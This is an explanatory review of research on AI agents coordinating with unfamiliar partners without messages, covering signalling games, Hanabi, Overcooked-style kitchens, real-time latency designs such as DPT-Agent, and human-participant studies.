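Removing the wall, like pressing the recipe button in the kitchen, informs Bob regardless of what he believes about Alice. The light is more like the onion on the counter, because what Bob learns from it depends on those beliefs.

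In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted in its reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and that removing the wall was safe. It still used the light, reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option, cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that the "natural convention" was for "on" to mean dog, and didn't consider declining to guess.

Gemini always used the same convention, so two copies of it coordinated well. Over 100 repeated prompts, Hayler and colleagues found that three other models, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, consistently turned the light on for both animals, so no partner could have used the light to tell which animal it was.

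Two smaller open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the safe policy. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they declined to guess when they saw only the light. Both are weaker than the frontier models at mathematics and coding.

### More reasoning and different wording

If careless thinking were the problem, more reasoning should help. Hayler and colleagues varied the reasoning effort for five models. They report average scores for the first two models in the table and, for the other three, how often the model removed the wall when playing Alice.

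| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, score | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, score | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, wall removed | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5, wall removed | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5, wall removed | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5 mini did worse with more reasoning. When it and Grok 4.1 Fast reasoned for longer, they more often came to assume that a shared convention existed. The differences for Grok 4.1 Fast are within the noise, however. More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal and Grok 4.5 somewhat. Newer models aren't reliably better either. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in at most 11% of cases, while the older GPT-5.2 did so in about 75%.

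The wording of the game also affected the models' choices, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When "light on" and "light off" became "red light" and "blue light", the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end the game at once. When told that its partner was a copy of itself, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases and otherwise turned the light on for both animals.

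Hayler and colleagues caution that they can't tell from these failures whether a model reasons poorly about how its partner will interpret the light or doesn't notice that the two of them have no convention. They also found that models were strongly averse to giving up the 5 points, which is a third possible explanation. It fits Gemini's reasoning best, because Gemini noticed that the convention was arbitrary and still gambled.

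One way to separate these explanations would be to ask Alice to estimate $q$ before she acts. A model that answered 0.9 would be wrong about its partner or about the convention. A model that answered 0.5 and used the light anyway would have a gap between belief and action like the one Goel and colleagues measured in the kitchen task.

### The tunnel and the other games

In seven of nine such games, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast failed often, even though each was playing with a copy of itself. Grok's failure rates in those seven games ranged from 4% to 53%, and GPT-5.2's from 9% to 22%. Hayler and colleagues count even the low rates as failures because games this simple should hardly ever go wrong.

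The Narrow Tunnel was one of the two exceptions. Two players start at opposite ends of a five-square tunnel and have to swap places. The middle square fits only one player, and each turn deducts a point. The conflict is like two cooks wanting the square below the pot. Grok never failed and GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of games, though it wasted about four turns per game on average.

The tunnel caused more trouble when the models had to write a program in advance to play both roles. GPT-5.2 wrote a rule that the player moving right goes first, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a rule that the player moving left goes first. If Claude's program controls the player moving right, both players wait. If they swap seats, both try to enter the middle square and neither gets in. Of the games that paired programs from different models, 17% failed. A model that chooses each move during the game can at least detect that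 its last move didn't work.

### Signals that resemble their meaning

Language models have an advantage over agents trained by reinforcement learning because they can use the meanings of the words for actions and objects. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a card game called Hint-Guess. One player knows which card in its partner's hand is the target and must hint at it by showing a card from its own hand. The players have no agreed code, but people tend to show a card that resembles the target. If no card does, they may show one that resembles none of the partner's cards, leaving the partner to work out the target by elimination.

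Four models played 12 games each in four types of situation. They chose the same hint that people chose in nearly every game, and their partners guessed correctly in 92 to 100% of games, depending on the situation. A few failures came from overthinking. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a card identical to the target. Grok 4.1 Fast held that card but sorted both hands alphabetically and chose a different one.

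*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares more than 20 models with people, is also more positive. It credits the models with "a remarkable ability to coordinate" through focal points, which are choices that stand out to everyone. This is compatible with the Cat and Dog result, because a focal point helps if both players see the same one, and Gemini and GPT-5.2 saw different ones.

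This could matter in a kitchen with a hidden recipe. An onion on the counter resembles an onion soup, so a language model might understand the signal when an unfamiliar partner places it there, even though self-play agents treat it as an arbitrary sign. If so, the estimate of $q$ would be well above 0.5.

Resemblance can also create new disagreements. In one game, players had to pick the same lever. One lever gave a slightly higher reward than the rest, and another had a big red arrow beside it. Programs written by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher reward, while those written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs.

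### General principles for both agents

Hayler and colleagues propose giving both agents the same short text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, before play. Under the first version, an agent should avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To identify such actions, the agent checks whether an equivalent signal could replace its planned one and whether two similar players could swap roles.

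The table shows the effect when each model plays with a copy of itself. Each cell gives the average score and the share of failed games. In the ten-round game, the players repeat a version of Cat and Dog and can learn from earlier rounds. In Brittle Bridge, the players lose 1000 points if both stay on a bridge for more than one turn.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, no definition | Grok 4.1 Fast, with definition | GPT-5.2, no definition | GPT-5.2, with definition |
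|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.8, 53% | 5.0, 0% | 4.5, 9% | 5.0, 0% |
| Ten-round game | 95.8, 4% | 50.0, 0% | 82.7, 16% | 50.0, 0% |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.7, 14% | −15.9, 30% | −13.0, 10% | −13.7, 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | −5.6, 0% | −5.9, 0% | −8.9, 2% | −8.4, 2% |

In Cat and Dog, the definition solves the problem. In a further test with four different models, all 16 pairings scored exactly 5 with the definition and averaged about 3.3 without it. Showing the models worked examples of good coordination in other games raised the average to about 4.3, but some pairings still lost points. Each pairing played only five games, so both averages are rough.

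The definition lowered Grok's failure rate in six of the nine games and GPT-5.2's in five. In Brittle Bridge, Grok failed more often with the definition because each player waited for the other to cross first. Its average score was still much better, because without the definition a few collapses had each lost it 1000 points. The definition helped much less for models that wrote programs in advance, except in Cat and Dog and the lever game with the red arrow.

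In the ten-round game, this caution lowered the models' scores. Without the definition, they usually settled on a code within a round or two and earned most of the 100 points available. With it, they gave up points to reveal the answer in every round and earned 50. A kitchen episode with many deliveries resembles this game more than a single round of Cat and Dog. A better strategy in such a kitchen might be to press the recipe button once while also putting the right ingredient on the counter, so that the partner can learn the code and the pair can stop using the button.

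Hayler and colleagues also had a language model write and revise definitions, keeping those that raised scores. The result is a one-sentence instruction to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. It improved Grok's results more than the hand-written definition did. Neither definition raised scores in a small version of the card game Hanabi, where players must exchange information through a limited number of hints.

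### Do rules agreed beforehand count?

Agents that share a definition still exchange no messages during play, but whether they count as strangers depends on how specific the shared text is. Hu and colleagues allow designers to agree on a method but not on a strategy. The definition meets this rule because it doesn't mention animals, lights or walls, whereas an instruction that "light on" means cat would break it.

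Some rules are harder to classify. Designers could agree that when two codes are equally good, agents should match signals to meanings in alphabetical order. That rule is general, and it would earn 10 points instead of 5 in Cat and Dog, but it works only if both agents have the same description of the game. Cat comes before dog in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. Models that tried to use an ordering on their own also disagreed about whether "on" or "off" came first.

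The definition also requires less agreement than a code does. If Alice follows it and Bob has never seen it, she removes the wall, he sees the animal, and they still earn 5 points. If only Bob follows it, he doesn't guess what an unexplained light means, and they earn 0.5 points instead of risking −10.

*Great Minds Think Alike*, an ICML 2026 paper, uses more specific rules. Its method, Contextual Tacit Communication, is for agents that share tasks such as housework, see only part of their surroundings and can't send messages while acting. Before the agents start, the method uses a language model's scores for joint decisions to find situations where agents tend to conflict or duplicate each other's work. It writes rules for these situations and stores them in a memory. During the task, each agent looks up the rules that fit its current situation and adds them to its prompt.

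On three benchmarks for embodied agents (VIKI, C-WAH and TDW-MAT), this approach improved cooperation over the baselines and took less computation during the task than methods that exchange messages. *LLawCo* (Zhou, Gan and Cherian, 2026) takes a related approach in which embodied agents learn "laws of cooperation".

In a kitchen, such a memory might contain a rule that the cook nearest the plates fetches one when the soup is almost ready. That would prevent much of the duplicated work that ProAgent's controller can't detect. But like the labels in Yuan and colleagues' tests, such rules work reliably only if the same designer has set up both cooks.

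## Keeping pace in real time and playing with people

An agent can look up a stored rule almost instantly, but a language model can need several seconds to work out what a partner is doing. In many experiments this delay doesn't matter because the game pauses until the model answers. *VideoGameBench* (2025), which tests models on popular video games, includes a paused version to allow for the delay. In the live version, the model's chosen action often no longer fits the state of the game by the time it answers.

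### Two seconds in a kitchen

Suppose a game runs at four steps per second and the model takes two seconds to answer. When the agent sends the model a description of the kitchen, the partner is four steps from the plates and walking towards them. Eight steps pass before the answer arrives. By then the partner has reached the plates, picked one up and walked three steps back towards the pot.

An answer that the partner wants a plate and the agent should fetch an onion is still useful, though the agent can now see the plate in the partner's hands. But an answer that the soup is nearly ready and the agent should fetch a plate sends the agent to do a job the partner has already done. In both cases, the agent loses time waiting. If each skill takes eight steps and the agent stands still for eight steps before each one, a 400-step episode has room for 25 skills instead of 50.

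More generally, let the partner's skill last $n$ steps, the game run at $k$ steps per second, and the model take $L$ seconds. If the agent asks at a random moment during the skill, the partner is still busy with it when the answer arrives with probability

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{kL}{n}\right).$$

At four steps per second, an eight-step skill lasts two seconds, so that is 75% for an answer that takes half a second, 50% for one that takes one second and 0% for one that takes two seconds.

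A partner's habits last longer than any single task. A partner that has prepared all the meat so far will probably still be doing so half a minute later. A slow model is therefore better suited to inferring habits than to tracking the partner's current task, and something faster has to control the agent while the slow model runs.

### The Hierarchical Language Agent

*LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among three parts. The Slow Mind, which runs on GPT-3.5, interprets the human's requests and writes replies. The Fast Mind, a compressed version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, chooses skills such as "chop lettuce". The Executor is the controller.

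The human can speak or type to the agent, so this is not coordination without messages. Both minds receive each command at the same time. The Fast Mind starts acting on the raw words, then switches to the Slow Mind's interpretation when it is ready. The interpretation helps with a request like "one more", which makes sense only if the agent remembers that the human had just asked for chopped tomatoes.

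When the partner is silent, the Slow Mind only writes chat messages. The Fast Mind chooses a skill by adding a hand-written value for each skill to the model's score for it. The hand-written value counts for more when no command is outstanding. Neither is designed to infer a silent partner's subtask from the partner's movements.

Sixty volunteers played with the full agent and with versions that lacked one of the minds, with 15 people on each map. The table gives response times and average scores.

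| Agent | Seconds to choose a skill | Seconds per primitive action | Ring | Partition | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Mind and Executor | 4.16 | 0.61 | 81 | 33 | 102 | 61 |
| Fast Mind and Executor | 2.30 | 0.28 | 93 | 58 | 104 | 71 |
| All three parts | 1.07 | 0.08 | 114 | 100 | 130 | 117 |

The full agent's lead was largest in Partition, where neither cook can finish an order alone, and in Quick, where the game runs faster. Only 27% of the slow version's attempts to serve a dish had any effect, compared with 100% for the full agent. Liu and colleagues note that a useless action may have been wrong from the start or may have become impossible while the model was processing.

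The response times are those of 2023 models, but later work has kept the division of labour. *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes a similar split for an agent that can also give the human instructions.

### DPT-Agent

In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) aimed to build an agent that would adapt to a partner without being told what to do. (This is Shao Zhang, not the Zhang who built ProAgent.) Dual process theory is the idea in psychology that people think in two ways, a fast, intuitive one called System 1 and a slow, deliberate one called System 2.

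DPT-Agent's System 1 is built around a finite-state machine, a program that moves between predefined situations and has a rule for what to do in each. By default it works on the order closest to expiring, and it never waits for a language model. System 2 has two modules that run in the background. The theory-of-mind module reads the game's history and writes a note of fewer than 100 words about the partner's habits. The reflection module writes guidelines for the agent's own play.

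Another call to the language model turns the notes into a short list of urgent tasks for the state machine. A task can have a condition, such as "prepare beef if fewer than three pieces are cooked or cooking". The program checks the condition when it reaches the task rather than when the model writes it, so a late answer from the model does less harm.

In one game, the partner was a program that only prepared beef. By step 78, about 20 seconds in, the theory-of-mind module had detected this and recommended that the agent take over the lettuce, bread and assembly.

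The game runs at four steps per second for 500 steps. Burgers are worth 15 to 25 points, and each missed order or wrong delivery subtracts 10. The next table gives average scores with three rule-based partners, each doing one kind of job. ReAct and Reflexion are general methods that make a model reason before it acts, and Reflexion adds written self-criticism.

| Language model | Response time with DPT-Agent | ReAct | Reflexion | DPT-Agent without theory of mind | DPT-Agent |
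|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.1 s | −7 | 6 | 50 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 34.6 s | 21 | 21 | 57 | 74 |
| Average of 17 models | 10.1 s | 12 | 15 | 44 | 47 |

DeepSeek-R1 takes 34.6 seconds per answer, or about 139 steps, so a game has time for only three answers in a row. It still scored highest, which shows how well the design tolerates delay and also means that the state machine must have chosen most of the actions.

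The state machine scored 65 when it played alone in this kitchen without a language model. That was more than any language-model agent scored in the solo test, and more than DPT-Agent's average with a partner. The tests with partners did not include the state machine without a language model, so it is hard to say how much of DPT-Agent's score comes from the language model.

The theory-of-mind module improved the score for 10 of the 17 models and raised the average by about 2 points, which is well within the noise. Partners that do only one job should be the easiest to read. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some models are too weak at theory of mind to benefit.

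### Calling the model less often

Agents can also keep pace by calling the language model less often. *SyncPlan* (2026) makes a long plan and calls its language model again only when it detects that the plan no longer works, much as Goel and colleagues' agent interrupts itself only after a contradiction. In Overcooked kitchens that change, this made the waiting time 100 to 1000 times shorter than with language-model agents such as Mu and colleagues' adaptive one. In *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026), a planner runs alongside a fast controller. The planner sends a new instruction of 6 to 18 tokens (words or parts of words) when the controller signals that it should stop or when the planner decides to revise its plan.

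In Co-π-tree, a method from Beiwen Zhang and colleagues, who also ran the 2026 comparison of ProAgent with CausalPlan, the language model writes two sets of if-then rules before the game. One predicts the partner's behaviour from the scene and recent actions, and the other chooses the agent's skill given that prediction. The agent plays practice games with the rules, and the model then uses a log showing which predictions were wrong to rewrite the branch that seems to be at fault. A new version replaces the old one if it scores at least as well.

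During play, the agent just runs the rules. This reduced response time by 97%, and the agent scored about 11 points more than ProAgent on average over the five standard kitchens and both seats. But the rules can't change during a game, so the agent can adapt only to kinds of behaviour that the model accounted for in advance.

Practice also seems to matter. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, had DeepSeek-R1 write programs for a cooking game without such a cycle of revision. One program left the agent idle with an onion when all the pots were occupied, although it could have put the onion down and fetched a plate. Other programs differed on whether to cook or serve first, so an agent that switched between them went back and forth.

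### Games that do not wait

Wen and colleagues also measured how performance changes with time pressure. They counted time in tokens so that the results wouldn't depend on the computer's speed. The kitchen advanced one step each time the agent had used a fixed number of tokens. If the agent hadn't chosen an action by then, it stood still for that step.

The study compared three designs. The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length and then carried out a series of moves. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose one move per step. The third, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. Near the end of every step, its reactive model read the latest state of the kitchen and whatever the planning model had written so far, even if the plan was unfinished.

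| Tokens per game step | Planning agent | Reactive agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 16,000 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 8,000 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 4,000 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

The planning agent's score collapses between 16,000 and 8,000 tokens, while AgileThinker loses only about a quarter of its score at the fastest speed. The scale covers a small range, though, because the best possible result in the table is two soups in 100 steps. Each soup earns 28 points, including small rewards for picking up the plate and the soup, and a score of 1 equals 56 points.

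Even the fastest setting is slow by human standards, since 4,000 tokens take over three minutes at the 0.047 seconds per token that Wen and colleagues measured. They also repeated the test using clock time, with six minutes per step, so a 100-step game lasts ten hours. DPT-Agent's kitchen runs 1,440 times as fast. The scripted partner is also undemanding because it only carries onions to a pot or a counter. The results show how agents trade thinking against acting, but they provide little evidence of how well an agent would interpret a person's behavior in a live game.

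Running two models at once doesn't always help. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 in a harder kitchen, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.86 to 0.45 as time pressure rose, which put it below the reactive agent's 0.52.

Current frontier models also do much worse when the clock is running. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 50 games and web tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks with the clock paused and 14% with it running, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70% to 24%. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best model. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models acted every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds.

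Slow servers explain only part of this. When Tang and colleagues advanced the game clock by the same amount per token for every model, Claude reached 30% and Gemini 34%, still less than half of their scores with the game paused. More reasoning effort helped all six models in this comparison when the clock was paused, but had mixed effects when thinking took up game time. Speed alone is also not enough. One model responded in under a second but completed only 8% of the tasks in all three attempts. In *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), GPT-6 Luna solved just 29.8% of real-time tasks even with the game paused.

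Time limits may especially hurt performance when agents have to work together. *ROAR* (2026) tested models in a multiplayer shooting game, and every model's average score fell under real-time limits, with the largest drop in the cooperative level.

Training can help a model decide how long to think. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on versions of Frogger and Snake that kept moving while it reasoned and sped up as training went on. The model received new observations in the middle of its reasoning, so it could change its plan before acting. On an unfamiliar Frogger task at the fastest speed, 50 tokens per step, it won 69% of games. A model trained on paused games won none, because a car always hit the frog while the model was thinking. These games have no partner, but the method addresses the problem in the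 two-second example, because a model that sees its partner pick up the plate while it is still reasoning can drop its own plan to fetch one.

### People and the agent that reads them

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested an agent with human players, varying both messages and partner inference. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini and was an earlier version of the group's DPT-Agent, with much the same parts. The kitchen was a ring around a long counter, where the cooks had to avoid blocking each other and could easily start on the same burger.

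The researchers recruited 80 people and analyzed data from 68, excluding those who played passively or didn't finish. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups: messages both ways, messages from the human only, messages from the agent only, and no messages. People sent messages by pressing buttons for requests such as "We need bread". Everyone played three games with an agent that had the theory-of-mind module and three with one that didn't, without being told how the two differed. The table gives the average of each person's best score.

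| Messages | People | Without theory of mind | With theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 177 | 181 |
| From the human only | 17 | 176 | 169 |
| From the agent only | 17 | 169 | 170 |
| Both ways | 16 | 164 | 165 |

The silent teams scored highest. They beat the teams in which both the person and the agent could send messages by about 15 points, the value of one lettuce burger, and the effect of messages was statistically significant. Participants reported that sending messages added to their workload and that paying attention to the agent's messages while cooking was hard. However, most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game, so pressing the buttons can't have taken much of their time. They mostly inferred what the agent was doing by watching it.

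Theory of mind had no significant effect on the score. Averaged over everyone, the difference between the two agents is close to zero.

Theory of mind did change what people thought of the agent. They agreed more strongly that the agent with theory of mind understood them (p < .001, an effect of about a third of a standard deviation). They also felt that they understood it better, though that effect was half as large. Many participants judged whether the agent understood them by whether it complemented their work and avoided repeating it. The agent's share of the work was slightly higher with theory of mind, by 2 percentage points.

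### When scores and impressions part

The later study of DPT-Agent also had 68 valid participants, each playing two games with each of four agents. All four agents used GPT-4o-mini. Participants could use only the arrow keys and space bar.

| Agent | Score, first kitchen | Score, second kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 99 | 115 |
| Reflexion | 98 | 120 |
| DPT-Agent without theory of mind | 103 | 152 |
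| DPT-Agent | 112 | 161 |

With human partners in the first kitchen, DPT-Agent leads ReAct by about 13 points. It led by about 60 with the rule-based partners in the same kitchen, using the same language model. Much of the change is probably because the researchers gave ReAct and Reflexion a state machine as well for the human study. This supports the suspicion that most of DPT-Agent's earlier advantage came from its fast, hand-written part.

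Theory of mind adds 8 or 9 points in each kitchen, about half the value of a burger, but each average has a standard error of 5 to 8 points. Together, the two human studies are compatible with a small benefit or none.

In the first kitchen, people ranked the agent with theory of mind highest as a collaborator and as the one they preferred. In the second, they ranked the version without it higher on both counts, though they scored slightly lower with that version. The researchers suggest that people like a partner that does more of the work. An agent can gain approval without raising the score, as in the 2024 study, or raise the score slightly and lose some approval. A favourable questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that the agent's inferences helped the team, and a score alone doesn't show whether a person felt understood.

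### How people differ from human proxies

Before the 2024 study, the researchers paired each version of their agent with a fixed, rule-based teammate for ten games. The version with theory of mind averaged 136 points and the version without it averaged 115.5, but this 20.5-point gap was only about one and a half standard errors. The gap disappeared when the agents played with people.

This could be due to chance or to the difference between the partners. A fixed teammate doesn't compensate for an agent that misreads it. A person who notices that the agent always goes for the lettuce can start on the beef, so the team divides the work well even though the agent has inferred nothing.

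Human proxies don't learn during an episode, so they are closer to fixed teammates than people are. The scores that ProAgent and DTPAgent earned with proxies therefore don't include the help that a person gives by adapting. They also don't include the trouble that can arise when both cooks adapt, such as changing plans at the same time and clashing again.

Adaptation also makes a person's habits harder to interpret. Suppose a person cooks beef at first because the agent is busy with the lettuce. The theory-of-mind module may record a preference for beef and keep the agent on the lettuce. The team may do well and the note will look correct, but the person might have taken the lettuce just as readily if the agent had started with the beef. A proxy that imitates average play can't show whether this is happening. An experimenter could test for it by having the agent switch jobs mid-game and checking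 whether the person switches too.

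## Whether high scores show that an agent has read its partner

An agent can cook well with a partner without working out what the partner intends. Suppose it follows one fixed rule: if soup is cooking or ready and nobody is holding a plate, fetch a plate, and otherwise fetch an onion. When the partner picks up a plate, this agent goes for an onion, which looks considerate even though the rule uses only what is in the pots and in the cooks' hands. The rule fails mainly when the partner is walking to the plates but hasn't reached them, and the agent then usually wastes one trip. DPT-Agent's state machine, which uses hand-written rules of this kind, scored 65 points alone and without a language model.

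### GPT-4 at cooking and at cards

The study by Agashe and colleagues, first posted in 2023 and published in 2025, uses old models but illustrates the problem well. Two copies of GPT-4-turbo cooking together outscored the trained agents in three of the five standard kitchens: Asymmetric Advantages (260 points), Forced Coordination (180, against 170 for the higher-scoring trained agent) and Counter Circuit (160 against 140). They trailed in Cramped Room (173 against 217) and Coordination Ring (140 against 191).

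The same model did far worse at Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Hints are limited, so a player has to work out why its partner chose a particular one. GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.3 out of 25 points with a copy of itself, while three kinds of trained agent averaged about 24.

Private conventions explain some of that gap. Simplified Action Decoder, one of the trained agents, fell from 23.7 points with a copy of itself to 11.3 and 8.0 with two unfamiliar partners, while GPT-4-turbo scored 15.0 and 12.0 with the same partners. But conventions can't explain the whole gap, because Off-Belief Learning, which trains agents to give hints that don't depend on them, also reached 24.1 with a copy of itself.

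For Hanabi, Agashe and colleagues added a step in which the model interprets its partner's last action before choosing its own. Without this step, the score fell from 13.3 to 10.3. They also used it in a game where two players flee from a pursuer. The pair escaped in 83% of games with the step and 50% without it, which probably means five games out of six and three out of six. They left the step out of Overcooked because it would have been slow and expensive, with benefits they describe as marginal.

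The agent that beat the trained cooks had no separate step for thinking about its partner. Its prompt also left out Bob's past actions, so it had no record from which to learn his habits. An agent evidently doesn't need such a step or record to score well in these kitchens.

### The 198 questions

Agashe and colleagues wrote 66 scenarios, 25 of them from Overcooked, and asked three multiple-choice questions about each to test the underlying skills separately. The first tests whether the model understands its surroundings, such as how many more onions a pot needs. The second is about the partner (in Overcooked, what the partner intends to do). The third, which they call joint planning, is about the best next action.

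GPT-4-turbo answered more than 80% of the questions about the surroundings correctly and did fairly well on those about the partner. No model reached 40% on joint planning, and some open models did worse than random guessing.

The joint planning result is hard to reconcile with the cooking scores, because the model has to answer the same question at every turn of the game. This is partly because the planning scenarios are deliberately difficult and come from four different games. Mistakes in the kitchen may also have little effect on the score. A cook who fetches an onion when a plate would have been better loses some time, but can still use the onion in the next soup.

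Agashe and colleagues also compared four models' answers with their scores in the games. Overcooked scores correlated strongly with understanding the surroundings and more moderately with reasoning about the partner. In Hanabi, both correlations were strong. This fits the idea that Overcooked requires less inference about the partner. But with only four models, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the difference between two such correlations is even less certain.

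The questions about the partner are also limited by the information they provide. In one example from Overcooked, Alice is holding an onion, and Bob stands empty-handed beside a pot that contains one onion. The model has to choose Bob's intended action from a list of 13. The question gives Bob's current position but not how he got there or what he usually does, so the model can only work out what a sensible cook would do in his place.

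Agashe and colleagues also removed every question that seemed ambiguous, so that each remaining question had a clear answer. This is reasonable for a quiz, but it removed the cases that would best show whether a model can read a particular partner. In those cases, the right answer depends on the partner's past behaviour, so the question is ambiguous to anyone who sees only the current state.

In the tests with human proxies, GPT-4-turbo played one game from each starting position. In nine of the ten games, it outscored an agent trained with a model of human play, so it was probably the better partner overall. The individual results are rough because the score in a single game is always a multiple of 20. In Cramped Room, for instance, GPT-4-turbo scored 160 from both positions, while the trained agent averaged 156 from one and 164 from the other.

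### Looking for the partner in an agent's memory

Researchers can examine small trained agents more directly than they can most language models. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained cooking agents with recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The agents' partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agents couldn't see these speeds, and their training didn't reward estimating them. But they had an extra action that assigned their partner to one of the two jobs, so they could deliver more soup if they knew which job suited the partner.

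After training, the researchers tried to predict the partner's speed from the agent's memory using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than ones trained on random numbers. They became more accurate as the episode went on, so the agent's memory was accumulating information about its partner.

The title's "only when it matters" is too strong. For agents that couldn't set the partner's job, the probes were much less accurate, but they still improved during the episode. They were more accurate for an agent that had trained with a single partner and so had no reason to tell partners apart. That agent's memory probably held traces of recent events, such as how quickly onions arrived in the pot, and a probe can estimate the partner's speed from these traces. A successful probe shows that the information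 is in the agent's memory, but the agent may not be using it.

An agent's behavior is better evidence than its score that it has read its partner. An agent that had trained with varied partners gave each new partner more time on whichever job that partner did faster. The researchers also trained agents with partners that could change mid-episode. Halfway through a 600-step test, they replaced the partner with one that had the opposite strengths. The agent moved the new partner to the other job, and soup production rose again.

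The extra action gives the agent more control than a message would, though, because the partner always does the job the agent selects. In an ordinary silent kitchen, the agent can influence its partner only through where it goes and what it leaves on the counters.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also had to limit the agent's own speed. When it could act more often, it learned a strategy that did not depend on the partner's strengths. A fast enough agent can get most of the reward by doing the work itself, so it gains little during training from learning about its partner.

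In another experiment, the agent saw only its own square and whatever it was holding. It delivered 9.4 soups per episode when trained with varied partners and 5.8 when trained with one. It couldn't see its partner, so it must have adapted to the results of the partner's work. Doing well with both good and bad partners therefore doesn't prove that an agent interprets their movements.

### Predicting the partner's next move

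Patrick Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent called CECP with many partners in many computer-generated kitchens. CECP also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. That depends partly on what the partner does, so the researchers could see from its predictions which way it expected its partner to move.

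These predictions were right more often than chance, with both trained partners and people. Chance is easy to beat, because a cook walking in one direction usually takes another step the same way. Without the prediction task, CECP scored lower with unfamiliar agents. But predicting the next state also teaches an agent how the kitchen works, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from predicting the partner.

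Probes could also be used to predict from CECP's memory whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and the predictions became more accurate over the episode. Probes didn't find this in CEC, an earlier agent that had trained in varied kitchens but only with itself. When the researchers applied CECP's probes to games with people, the estimated skill loosely matched how much experience people said they had. Patrick Zhang and colleagues conclude that the memory captures a partner's broad level of skill but not the details of what the partner intends.

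In games with 73 people, CECP scored higher than five other trained agents in two kitchens where it had never trained. Participants also rated it as more adaptable. An agent may therefore need only a rough estimate of its partner's skill to do well in these kitchens.

### Choosing a strategy from inferred intentions

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) presents TBS, an agent that explicitly predicts intentions. It has a specialist strategy for each group of similar partners and switches strategies during play.

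To form the groups, the researchers start with pairs of agents that trained together. They swap members between two pairs, $A$ and $B$, and compare the scores with what the original pairs achieve. If $J_{AB}$ is the score of $A$'s first member with $B$'s second, the similarity of the pairs is

$$\frac{J_{AB} + J_{BA}}{J_{AA} + J_{BB}}.$$

If each pair scores 200 by itself and the mixed pairs score 150 and 130, the similarity is 280/400, or 0.7. Pairs with high similarity go into the same group.

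For each group, a network learns to predict which object a partner will interact with next, such as an onion dispenser or a pot. A general network learns the same task from all the groups together. At each time step during play, TBS finds the group whose network agrees best with the general one and uses that group's specialist.

In six of seven layouts, TBS with a full view of the kitchen matched or beat a single agent trained with all the partners. It did worse without the selection step, which is good evidence that identifying the kind of partner helped. The evidence that intentions matter is weaker, because versions that distinguished only 11 or 6 possible intentions scored about the same as the full version with 44, and so did one that predicted only primitive actions.

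Ni and colleagues also measured how often TBS chose the same action as the teammate that had trained with the current partner. This is a sensible standard because that teammate had learned the partner's conventions. TBS matched the teammate's actions more often than most of the alternatives did. CBPR, a Bayesian method, matched them even more often but had a lower average score. Two agents can make the same soup through different actions, so an action that differs from the teammate's isn't necessarily a mistake.

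### How GAMMA and TALENTS adapt

GAMMA and TALENTS outscored the language-model agents in most of Goel and colleagues' burrito tests. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a recording of play into a short list of numbers and learns to predict the player's actions from them. These numbers describe the player's style.

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAMMA, which uses the autoencoder to create training partners. New lists of numbers produce partners with new styles, including blends of the recorded ones, and a single agent learns by reinforcement to cook with all of them. During play, the agent doesn't identify its partner's style as a separate step, so any adaptation comes from what it learned in training about responding to different behaviour.

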